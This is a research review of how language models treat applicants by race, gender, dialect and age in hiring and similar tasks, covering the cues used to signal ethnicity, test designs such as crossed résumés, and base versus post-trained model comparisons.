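More recent work has looked at combinations of identity and qualifications. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate fictional people applying for a loan, a job and a flat. Each description stated the person's race and gender outright, and whether they were young or old, had Western citizenship and held an undergraduate degree. All combinations of these five attributes made 32 profiles for each setting, and each model rated each profile ten times.

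The hiring task concerned an operations manager with eight years of relevant experience and every essential skill. White men without degrees averaged 92.71 out of 100, and Black women with degrees averaged 96.37, a difference of 3.66 points. White men without degrees also had the lowest average of the eight groups in the other two settings. The pattern was less consistent in individual models, where this group had the lowest average, sometimes tied, in 30 of 54 combinations of model and setting.

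The title could suggest that the models are biased against this group in particular. Statisticians would call that an interaction, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on another. For example, being White might lower a man's rating more if he has no degree. Chupilkin does not report a test for interactions, but the published averages allow a rough check.

In hiring, Black applicants scored 1.14 points above White ones, women scored 0.37 above men, and graduates scored 2.13 above non-graduates. Each attribute appeared in exactly half the profiles. If the effects simply add up, a White man without a degree should therefore fall below the overall average of 94.68 by half of each effect:

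94.68 − (1.14 + 0.37 + 2.13)/2 = 92.86

His actual average was 92.71, 0.15 points lower. The same sum is within about 0.1 points of the actual figure for loans and for flats. The group comes last because it has the lower-rated value on all three attributes, and combining them adds almost no further disadvantage. The largest part of its disadvantage in hiring comes from lacking a degree, which an employer may have a legitimate reason to consider.

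The ratings were bunched near the top of the scale, so the test could have missed an interaction. One hiring rating in seven was a perfect 100, which left the strongest profiles no room to score higher. Using a weaker candidate, nearer the line between acceptance and rejection, would improve the test.

### Why the studies point in different directions

Differences between models are part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues gave the models the same task and still found gaps ranging from 2.12 points for White names to 3.01 for Black names. But the age of the models cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 produced different results in different studies. It favoured White names when it answered yes or no about entry-level jobs, and it favoured minority applicants when it scored prospective teachers. In the email study it accepted about 26 per cent of applicants from each of the three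 ethnic groups, averaged across men and women. The researchers may have used slightly different versions of GPT-3.5, but the tasks also differed greatly.

Gaebler and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and Claude 2, both from 2023, and neither fits the idea that models from that year generally favoured White applicants. The evidence for a reversal between generations comes from only one older model on one task.

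The Texas school district's unusually diverse population could also have led a model to rate minority teachers as a better fit. Gaebler and colleagues checked this by replacing the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and GPT-3.5 still gave minority applicants higher scores. They got similar results when they removed the interview transcripts or the request for a written summary. These checks make several simple explanations less likely, although they all used the same scoring scale and underlying teaching applications.

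The effect of the type of output requested is harder to assess. A yes-or-no question detects a preference only when it changes the decision, while a score can register a smaller effect. An embedding model measures the similarity between texts and makes no decision about applicants. Asking a model to choose between two applicants can also give a different result from asking it to rate each one alone. Keita and colleagues avoided part of the problem by giving the same résumés to five models and asking each for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. They found that racial differences were less consistent across models than the difference between men and women. But they did not ask for an interview decision, so their results cannot explain why the callback studies conflict with the others.

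The strongest evidence comes from varying the information in the application. In the email study, one version of Llama 2 accepted Black names 1.5 points more often than White names when the prompt gave no qualifications. When the prompt described the applicant as "somewhat qualified", the same model, given the same names and task, accepted White names 3.6 points more often.

How much a name can affect the result also depends on the applicant's qualifications. Mistral's model accepted about 98 or 99 per cent of highly qualified applicants in all six groups. Among somewhat qualified applicants, its acceptance rates ranged from 43 per cent for White women to 53 per cent for White men. A study that uses only excellent résumés may therefore find almost no gap between groups, even if the model treats borderline applicants from those groups quite differently.

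Details about the employer can have a similar effect. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with prompts on which models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates, even though every prompt told the model not to discriminate. The fourteen-model test used prompts with little detail, so its small gaps may understate those the same models would show with a full job description and a strict quota.

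### Did post-training reverse the gap?

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training explains the change between generations. Under this hypothesis, early post-training left some of the preference for White applicants that base models absorb from human writing. Later post-training corrected for prejudice more strongly and overshot, so models came to favour Black names. They add that the newest methods may be making models neutral again. OpenAI's models fit this hypothesis well. They favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. Other companies' models fit it less well. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

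Comparing released models cannot establish the hypothesis, because a newer model may differ from an older one in training text, size and design as well as post-training. For example, the version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while a version with 70 billion, released a few months later, had no significant gap. Either its size or its training could be responsible.

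Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version is much better, since both begin with the same training text. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares ten such pairs. Each model chose between two applicants whose résumés stated their race. On average, the base models already selected Black applicants about 2 per cent more often than equally qualified White ones, and post-training increased this gap to about 10 per cent.

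The base models hardly responded to race or to the applicants' qualifications. Post-training increased the weight on each qualification by between 235 and 352 per cent, and the weight on race by 413 per cent. Much of this change could have come from the models learning to do the task, since a model that chooses almost at random cannot show much preference of any kind. The somewhat larger percentage increase for race is the best evidence here that post-training had an effect specific to race.

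In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) ran a similar comparison on ten other pairs of models, but used names to signal race. On average, post-training moved decisions towards Black applicants by 1 to 1.5 points. Two models accounted for nearly all of that shift. Google's Gemma 3 went from a gap of 7.1 points against Black applicants to almost none, and IBM's Granite 4 went from 6.5 points against them to 1 point in their favour. The study also found a more consistent shift against older applicants.

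So post-training can remove a preference for White names, as it apparently did in Gemma 3, and it can strengthen a preference for applicants identified as Black in the résumé. Neither study found that it usually turns the first preference into the second, and neither included GPT-3.5-turbo, the model on which the supposed reversal depends. A more direct test would post-train several copies of one base model, some with the material about race and discrimination and some without it, and give every copy the same paired applications. If the gap changed direction only in the copies trained on that material, the hypothesis would have much stronger support.

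## Signalling ethnicity: names, labels, dialect and other cues

A tester needs a way to tell a model that an applicant is Black, White or Hispanic. Most of the hiring studies above used names, and two stated the applicant's race outright. Testers can also write in a dialect, supply an earlier conversation with the user, or add a membership or second language to a résumé. Each cue also conveys information other than ethnicity, and that information differs between cues, so two careful studies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions.

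### What else a name conveys

Testers usually signal ethnicity with names because employers and chatbots often receive them, and because a tester can change a name without touching the rest of the text. But a first name often suggests class as well as race. Fryer and Levitt found that names strongly signalled socio-economic status among Black Americans born in the two decades before their study, but not among earlier generations. Americans are also less likely to recognise a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers tend to choose it (Jalen or Nia, for example, compared with DaShawn or Tanisha). Testers who pick names that everyone reads as Black will therefore tend to pick ones that also suggest a less educated family.

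The White and Black names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment on employers also differ in the education of the mothers who choose them. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of AI housing recommendations, reuses the names and classifies them by this measure. Eleven of the 18 White names are in the highest education band, but none of the 14 classified Black names are.

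Names also affect what people assume about a person's education and trustworthiness. In a survey of 1,500 Americans, described by the labour research institute IZA, respondents judged people with names they took to be Black to be 47 per cent less likely to hold a master's degree and 46 per cent less trustworthy than people with names they took to be White.

Beliefs about class that a name prompts do not always spoil an experiment. If a reader takes Tanisha to be Black and therefore assumes she left school early, rejecting her for that reason is racial discrimination. But if the reader takes both Tanisha and Nia to be Black and still treats Nia better, class may explain part of the result. A tester can look for this by comparing names within one ethnic group. Butler and Homola used an audit to defend names as a signal of race, but their evidence concerns people, and a language model may have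 different associations.

Besides class, a name may suggest that someone is an immigrant. Thuy, for example, may raise doubts about citizenship or fluency in English. Most American names also suggest an age, and Johfre found that people more often assume that people with older-sounding names are White. Language models process text in fragments called tokens. A common name is often a single token, while a rare one may take several, and Keita and colleagues cite evidence that this difference can change a model's output. How common a name is can even reverse a result, as it did in the résumé-search study described earlier.

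Language models pick up at least some of these associations. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) varied full names in tests of hiring, lending and medical triage, and separately checked what the names conveyed. The check recovered the intended race almost perfectly, but perceived social status varied with race. They therefore treat any gap in their results as a response to everything a name suggests.

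### How testers build a list of names

Researchers usually start with records that link names to race. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) provides one of the largest public sets, covering 136,000 first names. The data come from the voter files of six Southern states, where voters report their own race.

The researcher then decides how common a name must be and how strongly it must point to one group. An and colleagues kept names that occurred more than 1,000 times and assigned each to the group that made up over half of the people with that name. They took the 50 names with the highest share for each combination of race and gender. Fewer than 15 Asian names met these criteria, so their study of hiring emails had no Asian applicants.

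The limits vary between studies. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) counts a name as Asian, Black or Hispanic only if at least 90 per cent of the people with that name belong to the group. It requires only 70 per cent for White names, because people from other groups also adopt English names. A White name on its list can therefore be a weaker sign of ethnicity than a Black one.

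Choosing the names with the highest shares favours names that hardly anyone outside a small community uses. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) drew one of its name lists from the voter data in this way. The names for White men included Yitzchok, Vasilios and Patryk, and those for Black women included Fatou. These names suggest Orthodox Jewish, Greek, Polish and West African families, so a model could respond to those backgrounds as well as to race.

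Records show who has a name, but a tester also needs to know what readers infer from it. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) reports ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings on 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of the first names. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. A tester can use such ratings to find names that people reliably recognise as Black or White but rate similarly for education or class.

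*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) also relied on perceptions. It used the 40 first names that Americans in an earlier survey had most consistently associated with a particular race, and added the surnames Washington and Becker. It left out Denzel Washington because a model would associate the name with the actor.

A list needs many names because each one has associations of its own. Suppose a model's scores for names within a group vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of σ. If a tester picks k names at random for each of two groups, the choice of names alone adds this much uncertainty to the gap:

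standard error = σ × √(2/k)

If the effects of individual names within each group have a standard deviation (σ) of 2 points, testing one name per group gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the difference between groups. Using 50 names per group reduces it to 0.4 points, but repeating the same two names doesn't reduce it. A longer list also can't remove an association that most names in a group share, such as one with social class.

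### Labels, dialect, conversations and memberships

The clearest cue is an explicit label, such as a statement that the user is a Black man. A label adds few other associations, but it may make a model respond more cautiously than usual. Salinas and colleagues avoided labels because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt gave someone's race. Labels are also less realistic, since few people mention their race when they ask a chatbot about a salary.

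Dialect is a more natural cue, but it changes the wording of the request itself. The usual example is African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, which many but not all Black Americans speak. "I have had tremors for a week" becomes "I been having tremors for a week". The two sentences mean the same thing but differ in how formal they sound to many readers, and possibly in how often similar sentences appear in the model's training text.

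An earlier conversation can signal ethnicity through the user's interests and way of writing. It also changes the topic, length and tone of the prompt, so the model may be responding to any of these rather than to ethnicity.

Résumés offer further cues, such as membership of a society for Black engineers or a second language. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added details of this kind, each stereotypically associated with an ethnic group in Singapore, to anonymised résumés. In one test, 18 models chose between each altered résumé and a neutral version with the same qualifications. The paper treated a win rate of 50 per cent as fair, which is questionable because almost any extra interest might make a candidate more appealing, and a language can be a real qualification. Comparing win rates between groups would account for the general appeal of an extra interest, but not for the value of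 a language.

### Four cues on the same questions

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether these cues are interchangeable. They started with 501 questions in which users asked whether their symptoms called for a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether something that had happened to them was illegal. They chose questions whose answers should not depend on race, and limited the replies to yes, no or a dollar figure.

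Varying the wording, jobs and cities expanded the set to 14,440 questions. Adding cues that the user was Black or White, and male or female, brought the total to 14.8 million prompts. The prompts went to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2.

The researchers put names and labels in a short note about the user, as if the chatbot had remembered them. The names came from three lists that shared few names. For dialect, another model translated the questions into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and a native speaker checked all 546 components of the translations and corrected two. For conversation, the researchers placed a real exchange between a chatbot and a person of known race before the question. These exchanges came from two collections.

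For each question and cue, they calculated how far the cue moved the answer:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without any cue

They then correlated the shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 means that two cues raise and lower the answers to the same questions in proportion, and 0 means that their shifts have no linear relationship.

| Comparison | Approximate average correlation |
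|---|---|
| Different name lists, same group | 0.99 |
| Different collections of conversations, same group | 0.92 |
| Names and stated labels, same group | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues, same group | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, same group | 0.49 |
| All comparisons of different cues, same group | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

The choice of name list made almost no difference to the answers, but the type of cue mattered a great deal, more than the group it signalled. Adding a Black name to a note shifted the answers in nearly the same way as adding a White name, while a Black name and Black dialect often shifted them differently. Much of a cue's effect evidently has little to do with race.

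The exact correlations need some caution because every comparison subtracts the same uncued answers. A chance "yes" among those answers moves both sets of shifts in the same direction, so two cues with no effect would still produce a correlation of about 0.5 if the model answered each version of a question once. The design also made a high correlation more likely for names than for dialect. Each question appeared with 100 Black names from every list but in only one dialect version, and random variation in single answers lowers a correlation. This may explain part of the gap between 0.99 and 0.49.

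The evidence on gaps between Black and White users is independent of these correlations. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three subjects, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that did not overlap. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, some cues made a "yes" more likely for Black users and others made it less likely.

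Tonneau and colleagues also estimated how often a study with a single cue would get the direction of a gap wrong, taking the majority of cues in each case as correct. A single cue disagreed with the majority 32.4 per cent of the time. Because the majority may be wrong, this figure measures disagreement between cues rather than error. The majority also leans towards names, because three of the seven sources of cues were name lists. The gaps for names were usually close to zero, so their direction means little.

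### Whether the model recognised the group

The models often failed to recognise the intended group, which helps to explain the disagreement. When asked for the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified over 99 per cent of the users whose prompts stated that they were Black. Llama identified 14.5 per cent from dialect, and GPT-5.2 identified 9.7 per cent. Their rates ranged from 4.7 to 35.6 per cent for names, depending on the model and the list of names, and were below 2 per cent for conversations. OLMo 2 identified 65 per cent of Black users from labels and almost none from the other cues.

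Models do much better in some other studies, including the experiment on Texas teachers. A first name in a short note is probably a weaker cue than a full name on an application, though the wording of the question may matter too.

Second, the cues changed the language of the prompt. Conversations raised its reading difficulty by about five American school grades, and AAVE lowered it by about two thirds of a grade. Reading difficulty helped predict the answers in all nine cases, even after the researchers accounted for the race they intended to signal and the race the model inferred.

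The race a model inferred from a name often affected its answers more than the race the name was meant to signal. When giving health advice, Llama answered "yes" about 5 percentage points more often to users it classed as Black than to those it classed as White. The difference by intended race was only 0.4 points. This is suggestive, but the researchers did not randomly assign the model's guesses, and the names it classed as Black may differ from the others in other ways.

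A model's answers can vary with a user's dialect even when it fails a test of whether it recognises the user's ethnicity. OLMo 2 never identified a Black user from dialect, but its answers to AAVE and to standard English differed more than those of the other two models. People who write in AAVE would experience that difference whether or not the model had inferred their race.

### Dialect

In a 2024 study of dialect, Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched-guise method from linguistics, in which listeners judge one speaker in two varieties of a language without knowing that it is the same person. In the written version, a model reads text in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and in standard English and judges the writers. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the models in this study described African Americans comparatively positively when the prompt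 mentioned race, but negatively when only the dialect implied it. The contrast was especially marked in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained with human feedback. The models also suggested less prestigious jobs for writers of AAVE.

This may be because post-training had taught these models to speak carefully about Black people without changing how they reacted to the dialect. Haq and Saldías point to two other possible causes. AAVE makes up less than 0.2 per cent of the documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. And reward models, which score answers during post-training, often give standard English higher scores.

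The models in the 2024 study are now old, but later research has found similar results. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China rated texts in both varieties. All 19 gave writers of AAVE lower ratings for professional tone, education and suitability for hiring, and the hiring difference was statistically significant in 14. Sixteen models also rated these writers as less intelligent, and that difference was statistically significant in 11. Names produced a less uniform pattern.

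The intelligence ratings are stronger evidence of prejudice than the ratings of professional tone. Using AAVE is no sign of low intelligence, though it is arguably less conventional in business writing.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, also found bias against AAVE when models judged tweets one at a time. The bias grew when the models compared two tweets directly. Naming the dialect increased it further, so an explicit label does not always reduce bias. But the label in this experiment described a way of writing and didn't mention race. The researchers also told the models to judge the tweets' linguistic form, which probably drew more attention to dialect than most real tasks would.

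Across these studies, models tend to judge writers of AAVE harshly, but those writers do not always get worse advice. In Tonneau and colleagues' experiment, OLMo 2 gave AAVE prompts answers that were up to 8 per cent more favourable in one subject and 8 per cent less favourable in another.

### Combining cues on a résumé

Keita and colleagues combined several cues because real recruiters seldom learn someone's background from one word. Their résumés indicated ethnicity through a name and a closing clause about affiliations. For Arab, Asian and Hispanic applicants, the clause also mentioned a language. For White applicants, it mentioned a university alumni network, volunteer mentoring and education at institutions with a majority population. The researchers used at least 670 different full names for each group, which limited the influence of any single name.

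The results varied by model. For each model, the researchers made 30 comparisons of salary estimates between ethnic groups, always within the same sex. When the model acted as an ordinary recruiter, 19 comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5, 17 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for DeepSeek, 5 for Mistral and none for Llama. Across the study, Asian applicants ranked highest on average, and White and Native American applicants ranked lowest.

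In a check on 504 résumés, four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent of the Native American versions and 8 per cent of the White ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. These last two groups also had the lowest salary estimates, so the ranking of salary estimates may partly reflect how clearly a résumé suggested any minority background. Comparing the Black and White versions in this study is closer to comparing a Black applicant with one of unknown ethnicity.

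Combining the cues made the résumés more realistic but made it unclear which cue caused any difference in the results. A model might have responded to an Arabic name, the ability to speak Arabic, or both. Some of the affiliations could also count as professional experience.

A crossed design can separate these effects. The tester makes four versions of each résumé, with every combination of a Black or White name and a Black or White affiliation clause. Suppose the average salary estimates are as follows:

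| | White clause | Black clause |
|---|---|---|
| White name | $80,000 | $81,200 |
| Black name | $80,300 | $81,500 |

Changing the name raises the estimate by $300 with either clause, and changing the clause raises it by $1,200 with either name. Together they produce a $1,500 gap in favour of Black applicants. Comparing only the fully White and fully Black versions would reveal this gap but not that most of it came from the clause.

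Keita and colleagues ran an experiment like this for gender. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap between men and women, and descriptive wording accounted for the rest. The ethnic gaps have no such breakdown.

### Invented ethnic groups

Inventing the groups is another way to avoid the associations of real names. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a hiring game that psychologists had previously given to people. The model recommends workers for 40 jobs in a fictional town whose residents come from four villages, called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each round has one job and one applicant from each village. The model chooses an applicant, is told whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so.

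In the standard version, every applicant had a 90 per cent chance of success, whatever the village or job, but the models soon began to sort applicants into different kinds of work by village. If a Tufa doctor succeeded, a model might keep choosing Tufa applicants for similar jobs and never get the results that would show applicants from other villages were just as good. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, reports that the 15 models tested sorted applicants by village more strongly than human players did, and that OpenAI's o3 did so the most.

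This behaviour was a reasonable way to earn points, because when nine applicants in ten succeed, a model loses no points by repeating an early success. But it may keep a whole village out of the best jobs. Wu and colleagues then added a bonus that was highest for the first person hired from a village into a type of work and shrank with each further hire. With the bonus, almost all the models spread the jobs more evenly than random choice would have. Asking the models to be fair helped much less.

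The experiment shows that a model can create ethnic inequality from its own experience, even if it starts with no stereotype about the groups. A conventional paired-prompt test would miss this, because each decision is made in a fresh session with no feedback. But the game can't show how a model treats Black or Arab applicants, since it deliberately removes everything the model has learned about them. It also gives unusually little information about its applicants, who differ only in their village. In a related task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education generally reduced the sorting by ethnicity, though some models still relied on ethnicity considerably.

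### What a study with one cue can claim

A study that changes only names measures the effect of those names, which is not necessarily the effect of race, as Salinas and colleagues note of their own audit. To call the result ethnic bias, researchers need evidence that the model associated the names with the intended groups and that class, the rarity of the names or some other association does not explain the gap. They should also specify the cue in the conclusion, for example "bias against applicants with distinctively Black names".

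A finding of no gap needs even more care, because a model that ignores first names may still penalise AAVE or respond to a stated race. If the model didn't recognise the intended groups from the names, the test shows little about how it would treat applicants whose ethnicity was obvious. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each result separately, because an average could hide gaps in opposite directions.

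One cue can be enough for a narrow question. If an employer's software receives a name and a list of qualifications but nothing else that suggests ethnicity, a good name test covers the main way ethnicity could affect its decisions. A chatbot that processes people's own writing and has access to their earlier conversations also needs tests of dialect and conversation.

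## Signalling age and matching applicants of different ages

A tester can change the name on a résumé from Emily to Lakisha and leave every other line alone. Changing an applicant's age from 30 to 55 is harder, because a résumé mostly describes what someone has done as an adult, and the older applicant has 25 more years to account for. Those years usually bring experience, but they may also include time out for children or illness, and they put any formal training further in the past.

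Age is also continuous, so the size of a gap depends on which ages the tester compares. An employer who treats 30-year-olds and 50-year-olds alike may still reject 65-year-olds. Researchers often divide applicants at 40, the age at which US law starts to protect workers from age discrimination, but a 39-year-old and a 41-year-old look much the same to an employer.

### A 30-year-old and a 55-year-old

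Suppose a 30-year-old and a 55-year-old both left college at 22 and now want the same office job. The 30-year-old has eight years of office work. If the tester gives the 55-year-old the same eight years, the résumé leaves the other 25 years unexplained. A reader might suspect a long illness or a career that went wrong. If a model then rejects the older applicant, the tester can't tell whether it responded to age or to the missing years.

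The tester could instead give the 55-year-old 33 years of office work, which is closer to what a real applicant of that age would have. But the two applicants are then unequally qualified, and a model that treats them alike may be undervaluing the older one. Long experience can also count against the older applicant, because a reader may expect them to want more money or wonder why they are still applying for junior posts.

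Researchers who tested employers tried various compromises. Bendick and colleagues gave everyone ten years of similar work and filled the older applicants' earlier years with raising children or teaching in a high school. Lahey, who tested only women, listed just the last ten years for every applicant. Either kind of résumé could still put an employer off, as Neumark, Burn and Button (2015) point out in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*

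With a language model, the tester can run both versions of the older applicant and use the results as limits on the effect of age. Suppose the model accepts 60 per cent of the 30-year-olds, 48 per cent of the 55-year-olds with eight years' experience, and 57 per cent of those with 33 years. If unexplained years hurt an applicant and extra experience helps, age alone lowers the older applicant's acceptance rate by between 3 and 12 percentage points. The lower limit doesn't hold if the model marks applicants down for being overqualified.

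### Ways to signal age

Stating a person's age outright leaves no doubt about it. This is natural in a medical prompt, since patient notes usually begin with the patient's age, but few Americans put their age on a résumé.

A graduation year is more realistic. Neumark and colleagues downloaded over 25,000 résumés from a job-hunting website and found that 56 per cent gave the year the applicant left high school. But the reader has to work out the applicant's age, and a language model may use the wrong current year to do so. If someone left college at 22 in 1993, a model that uses 2024 will calculate their age as 53, when in 2026 they are 55. The tester can avoid this by stating the date in the prompt. A graduation year also shows how old a person's training is, which is harder to avoid. Someone with a computing degree from 1993 may have kept up with the field, but the degree isn't evidence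 that they have.

Length of career is the most ambiguous cue to age, because it is also a qualification. "Thirty years in accounts" makes an applicant sound both older and better prepared.

First names typical of a birth cohort give only a rough idea of age. An American called Linda is probably over 60, but many names stay popular for decades. Most also suggest ethnicity or class. Such names are more useful for keeping a résumé consistent. Neumark and colleagues gave each applicant a first name common in their birth cohort so that it would not contradict the graduation year.

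### Forty thousand applications in three age bands

Neumark and colleagues sent three applications for each of 13,371 job advertisements. The applicants were aged 29 to 31, 49 to 51 or 64 to 66, and all had names that suggested they were White. Women applied for administrative and retail sales jobs, and men for jobs in retail sales, security and cleaning.

The researchers wrote work histories that went back as far as 1970 and cut them off where necessary. Every younger applicant had about ten years of work. Some of the older applicants had only the same recent years, while others had a full career, which better resembled the real résumés they had downloaded. In some of the full careers, the applicant moved up to more responsible jobs and then stepped down to a simpler one, as many people do before they retire.

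Employers called back the middle group about 18 per cent less often than the youngest, and the oldest group about 35 per cent less often. Age reduced callbacks more for women than for men. In administrative work, the callback rate fell from 14.4 per cent for the youngest women to 10.3 per cent for the middle group and 7.6 per cent for the oldest. In sales, the only job for which both sexes applied, the rate was more than 10 percentage points lower for the oldest women than for the youngest women, and about 6 points lower for the oldest men than for the youngest men. Men in the middle group had no statistically significant disadvantage in any of the three jobs.

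In most jobs, whether an older applicant had a short or a full work history made no significant difference. The exception was cleaning, where older men with short histories were 9.4 percentage points less likely than younger men to get a callback, but there was no evidence of discrimination against older men with full histories. If the researchers had used only short histories, they would have reported age discrimination that may have been a response to the missing years.

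Experience may have mattered little elsewhere because these jobs required few skills. Neumark and colleagues suggest that someone who has done such work for ten years may not have much left to learn. That would not be true of engineers or managers, so the choice between short and full work histories could matter more in tests of skilled work.

Employers did not prefer older applicants who had risen to a better job and then stepped down over those who had spent decades in junior jobs. This suggests that they did not hold a lack of promotion against the second group.

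### When equal averages give unequal results

Matching applicants' experience perfectly would not solve a problem that the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised in 1993. Résumés leave out qualities that matter to employers, such as reliability. Two groups may be equal on average in these qualities, but one group may vary more than the other.

Suppose the quality of younger and older applicants follows a bell curve with an average of 0 in each group, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1 for younger applicants and 2 for older ones. An employer who calls back everyone above a threshold of 1 will choose about 16 per cent of younger applicants and 31 per cent of older ones, because the threshold is one standard deviation above the average for the younger group but only half of one for the older group. The employer seems to favour older applicants despite holding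 everyone to the same standard. With a lower threshold of −1, the employer seems to favour younger applicants, calling back 84 per cent of them and 69 per cent of older ones.

In general,

callback rate = Φ[(q + γ − c)/σ]

Here q is the quality visible on the résumé, c is the threshold, and σ is the standard deviation of the unseen qualities. γ is the penalty or bonus that the employer attaches to being older, and is zero for younger applicants. Φ converts the result into a share of the area under a bell curve. The researcher wants to know γ, but a difference in σ between the age groups can produce a gap when γ is zero, or hide one when it isn't.

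Researchers have reason to expect that older workers with the same résumé differ more from one another than younger ones do, since two 65-year-olds have had decades to develop differently and two 30-year-olds only a few years. To predict which way the result will be biased, researchers would also need to know whether the invented applicants look strong or weak compared with the employer's usual applicants.

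Neumark had earlier devised a correction that uses résumés of varying quality. In the example with a threshold of 1, suppose that a certificate adds 0.5 to every applicant's quality. The callback rate rises from 16 to 31 per cent for younger applicants and from 31 to 40 per cent for older ones. The younger group's average moves from 1 to 0.5 standard deviations below the threshold, and the older group's from 0.5 to 0.25. The certificate moves the older group half as far, so that group's spread must be twice as large. Doubling the older group's figures gives 1 and 0.5, the same as for the younger group, so the apparent preference for older applicants disappears.

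The calculation relies on the certificate being worth the same at both ages, which may not be true. Proof of computer skills might reassure an employer more about a 65-year-old than about a 30-year-old, and in the administrative jobs it did help older applicants more. Neumark and colleagues therefore used several skills. If only the spread differs, every skill should lose the same proportion of its effect among older applicants, and they found no statistically significant departure from this.

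The table gives the gap between the youngest and oldest groups before and after the correction. The figures for men come from *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique*, in which Neumark, Burn and Button (2016) counted only the older cleaners with full careers.

| Job and applicants | Gap against the oldest group, in percentage points | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative work, women | 6.7 | 5.4 |
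| Retail sales, women | 9.3 | 16.1 |
| Retail sales, men | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Security, men | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Cleaning, men | 3.2 | 8.4 |

The evidence of discrimination against older women remains after the correction. The 2016 paper overstates its result for men in sales when it concludes that the evidence "disappears completely". The correction more than tripled the standard error, from 1.2 to 3.9 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 points against older men to 7 points in their favour, which includes the original gap of 4.4 points. The gaps for security guards and cleaners grew, but the one for security guards is only weakly significant, and the estimate for cleaners is more than twice as uncertain as the one for sales. It remains unclear whether these employers discriminated against older men.

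### Whether the critique applies to a model

A model that screens résumés has no information about an applicant beyond the prompt, which the tester wrote, so it can't be responding to a fact about the older applicants that the tester failed to see. But it may have learned from human writing that older people vary more than younger people, and it could then behave as the critique describes, favouring older applicants when the standard is so high that most people fail and younger ones when most people pass.

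Whether that would count as bias depends on the purpose of the test. An economist who wants to measure dislike of older workers has to remove the effect of a difference in spread between age groups. An applicant has less reason to separate that effect from dislike, because a model that scores people by how variable their age group is supposed to be is still scoring them by age.

The critique is a good reason to test a model at more than one level of applicant quality. Running weak, average and strong résumés at each age takes little extra work. If older applicants do worse at every level, including levels where the model accepts nearly everyone and levels where it rejects nearly everyone, a difference in spread cannot be the whole explanation.

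### Ten models before and after post-training

Bone and colleagues varied age as well as race in their comparison of ten base models with their post-trained versions. They used labour-market data to generate 760 vacancies in 76 occupations that usually require a degree. Each vacancy had a fixed rival and a second applicant who appeared in eight versions, combining two races, two sexes and two age groups. The applicant's college graduation year implied an age of 22 to 35 in the younger versions and 45 to 58 in the older ones. The researchers left out ages 36 to 44 to keep the contrast clear.

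The model chose which of the two applicants to interview. It made each choice 20 times, with the applicants' order reversed in half the trials, giving 121,600 decisions per model version.

On average, the base models called back older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones. Post-training widened this gap by 3.6 points, to about 5.7. The paper describes post-trained models as "3.6% less likely" to call back older applicants, but the figure is in percentage points because it is a change in the difference between two callback rates. An applicant with only one rival should win about half the time, so a gap of 5.7 points means roughly 11 per cent fewer callbacks for older applicants than for younger ones.

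The next table compares the ten models. The second column shows how strongly each base model responds to a better match between an applicant's skills and the vacancy. Higher numbers mean a stronger response.

| Model | Base model's response to skills | Gap against older applicants, base model | Gap after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.23 | 3 points | 1 point |
| GLM 4 | 2.22 | 6 | 13 |
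| Falcon H1 | 1.92 | 4 | 2 |
| Ernie 4.5 | 1.71 | 0 | 2 |
| Olmo 3 | 1.30 | 5 | 9 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.59 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 5 |
| Moonlight | 0.06 | 0 | 5 |
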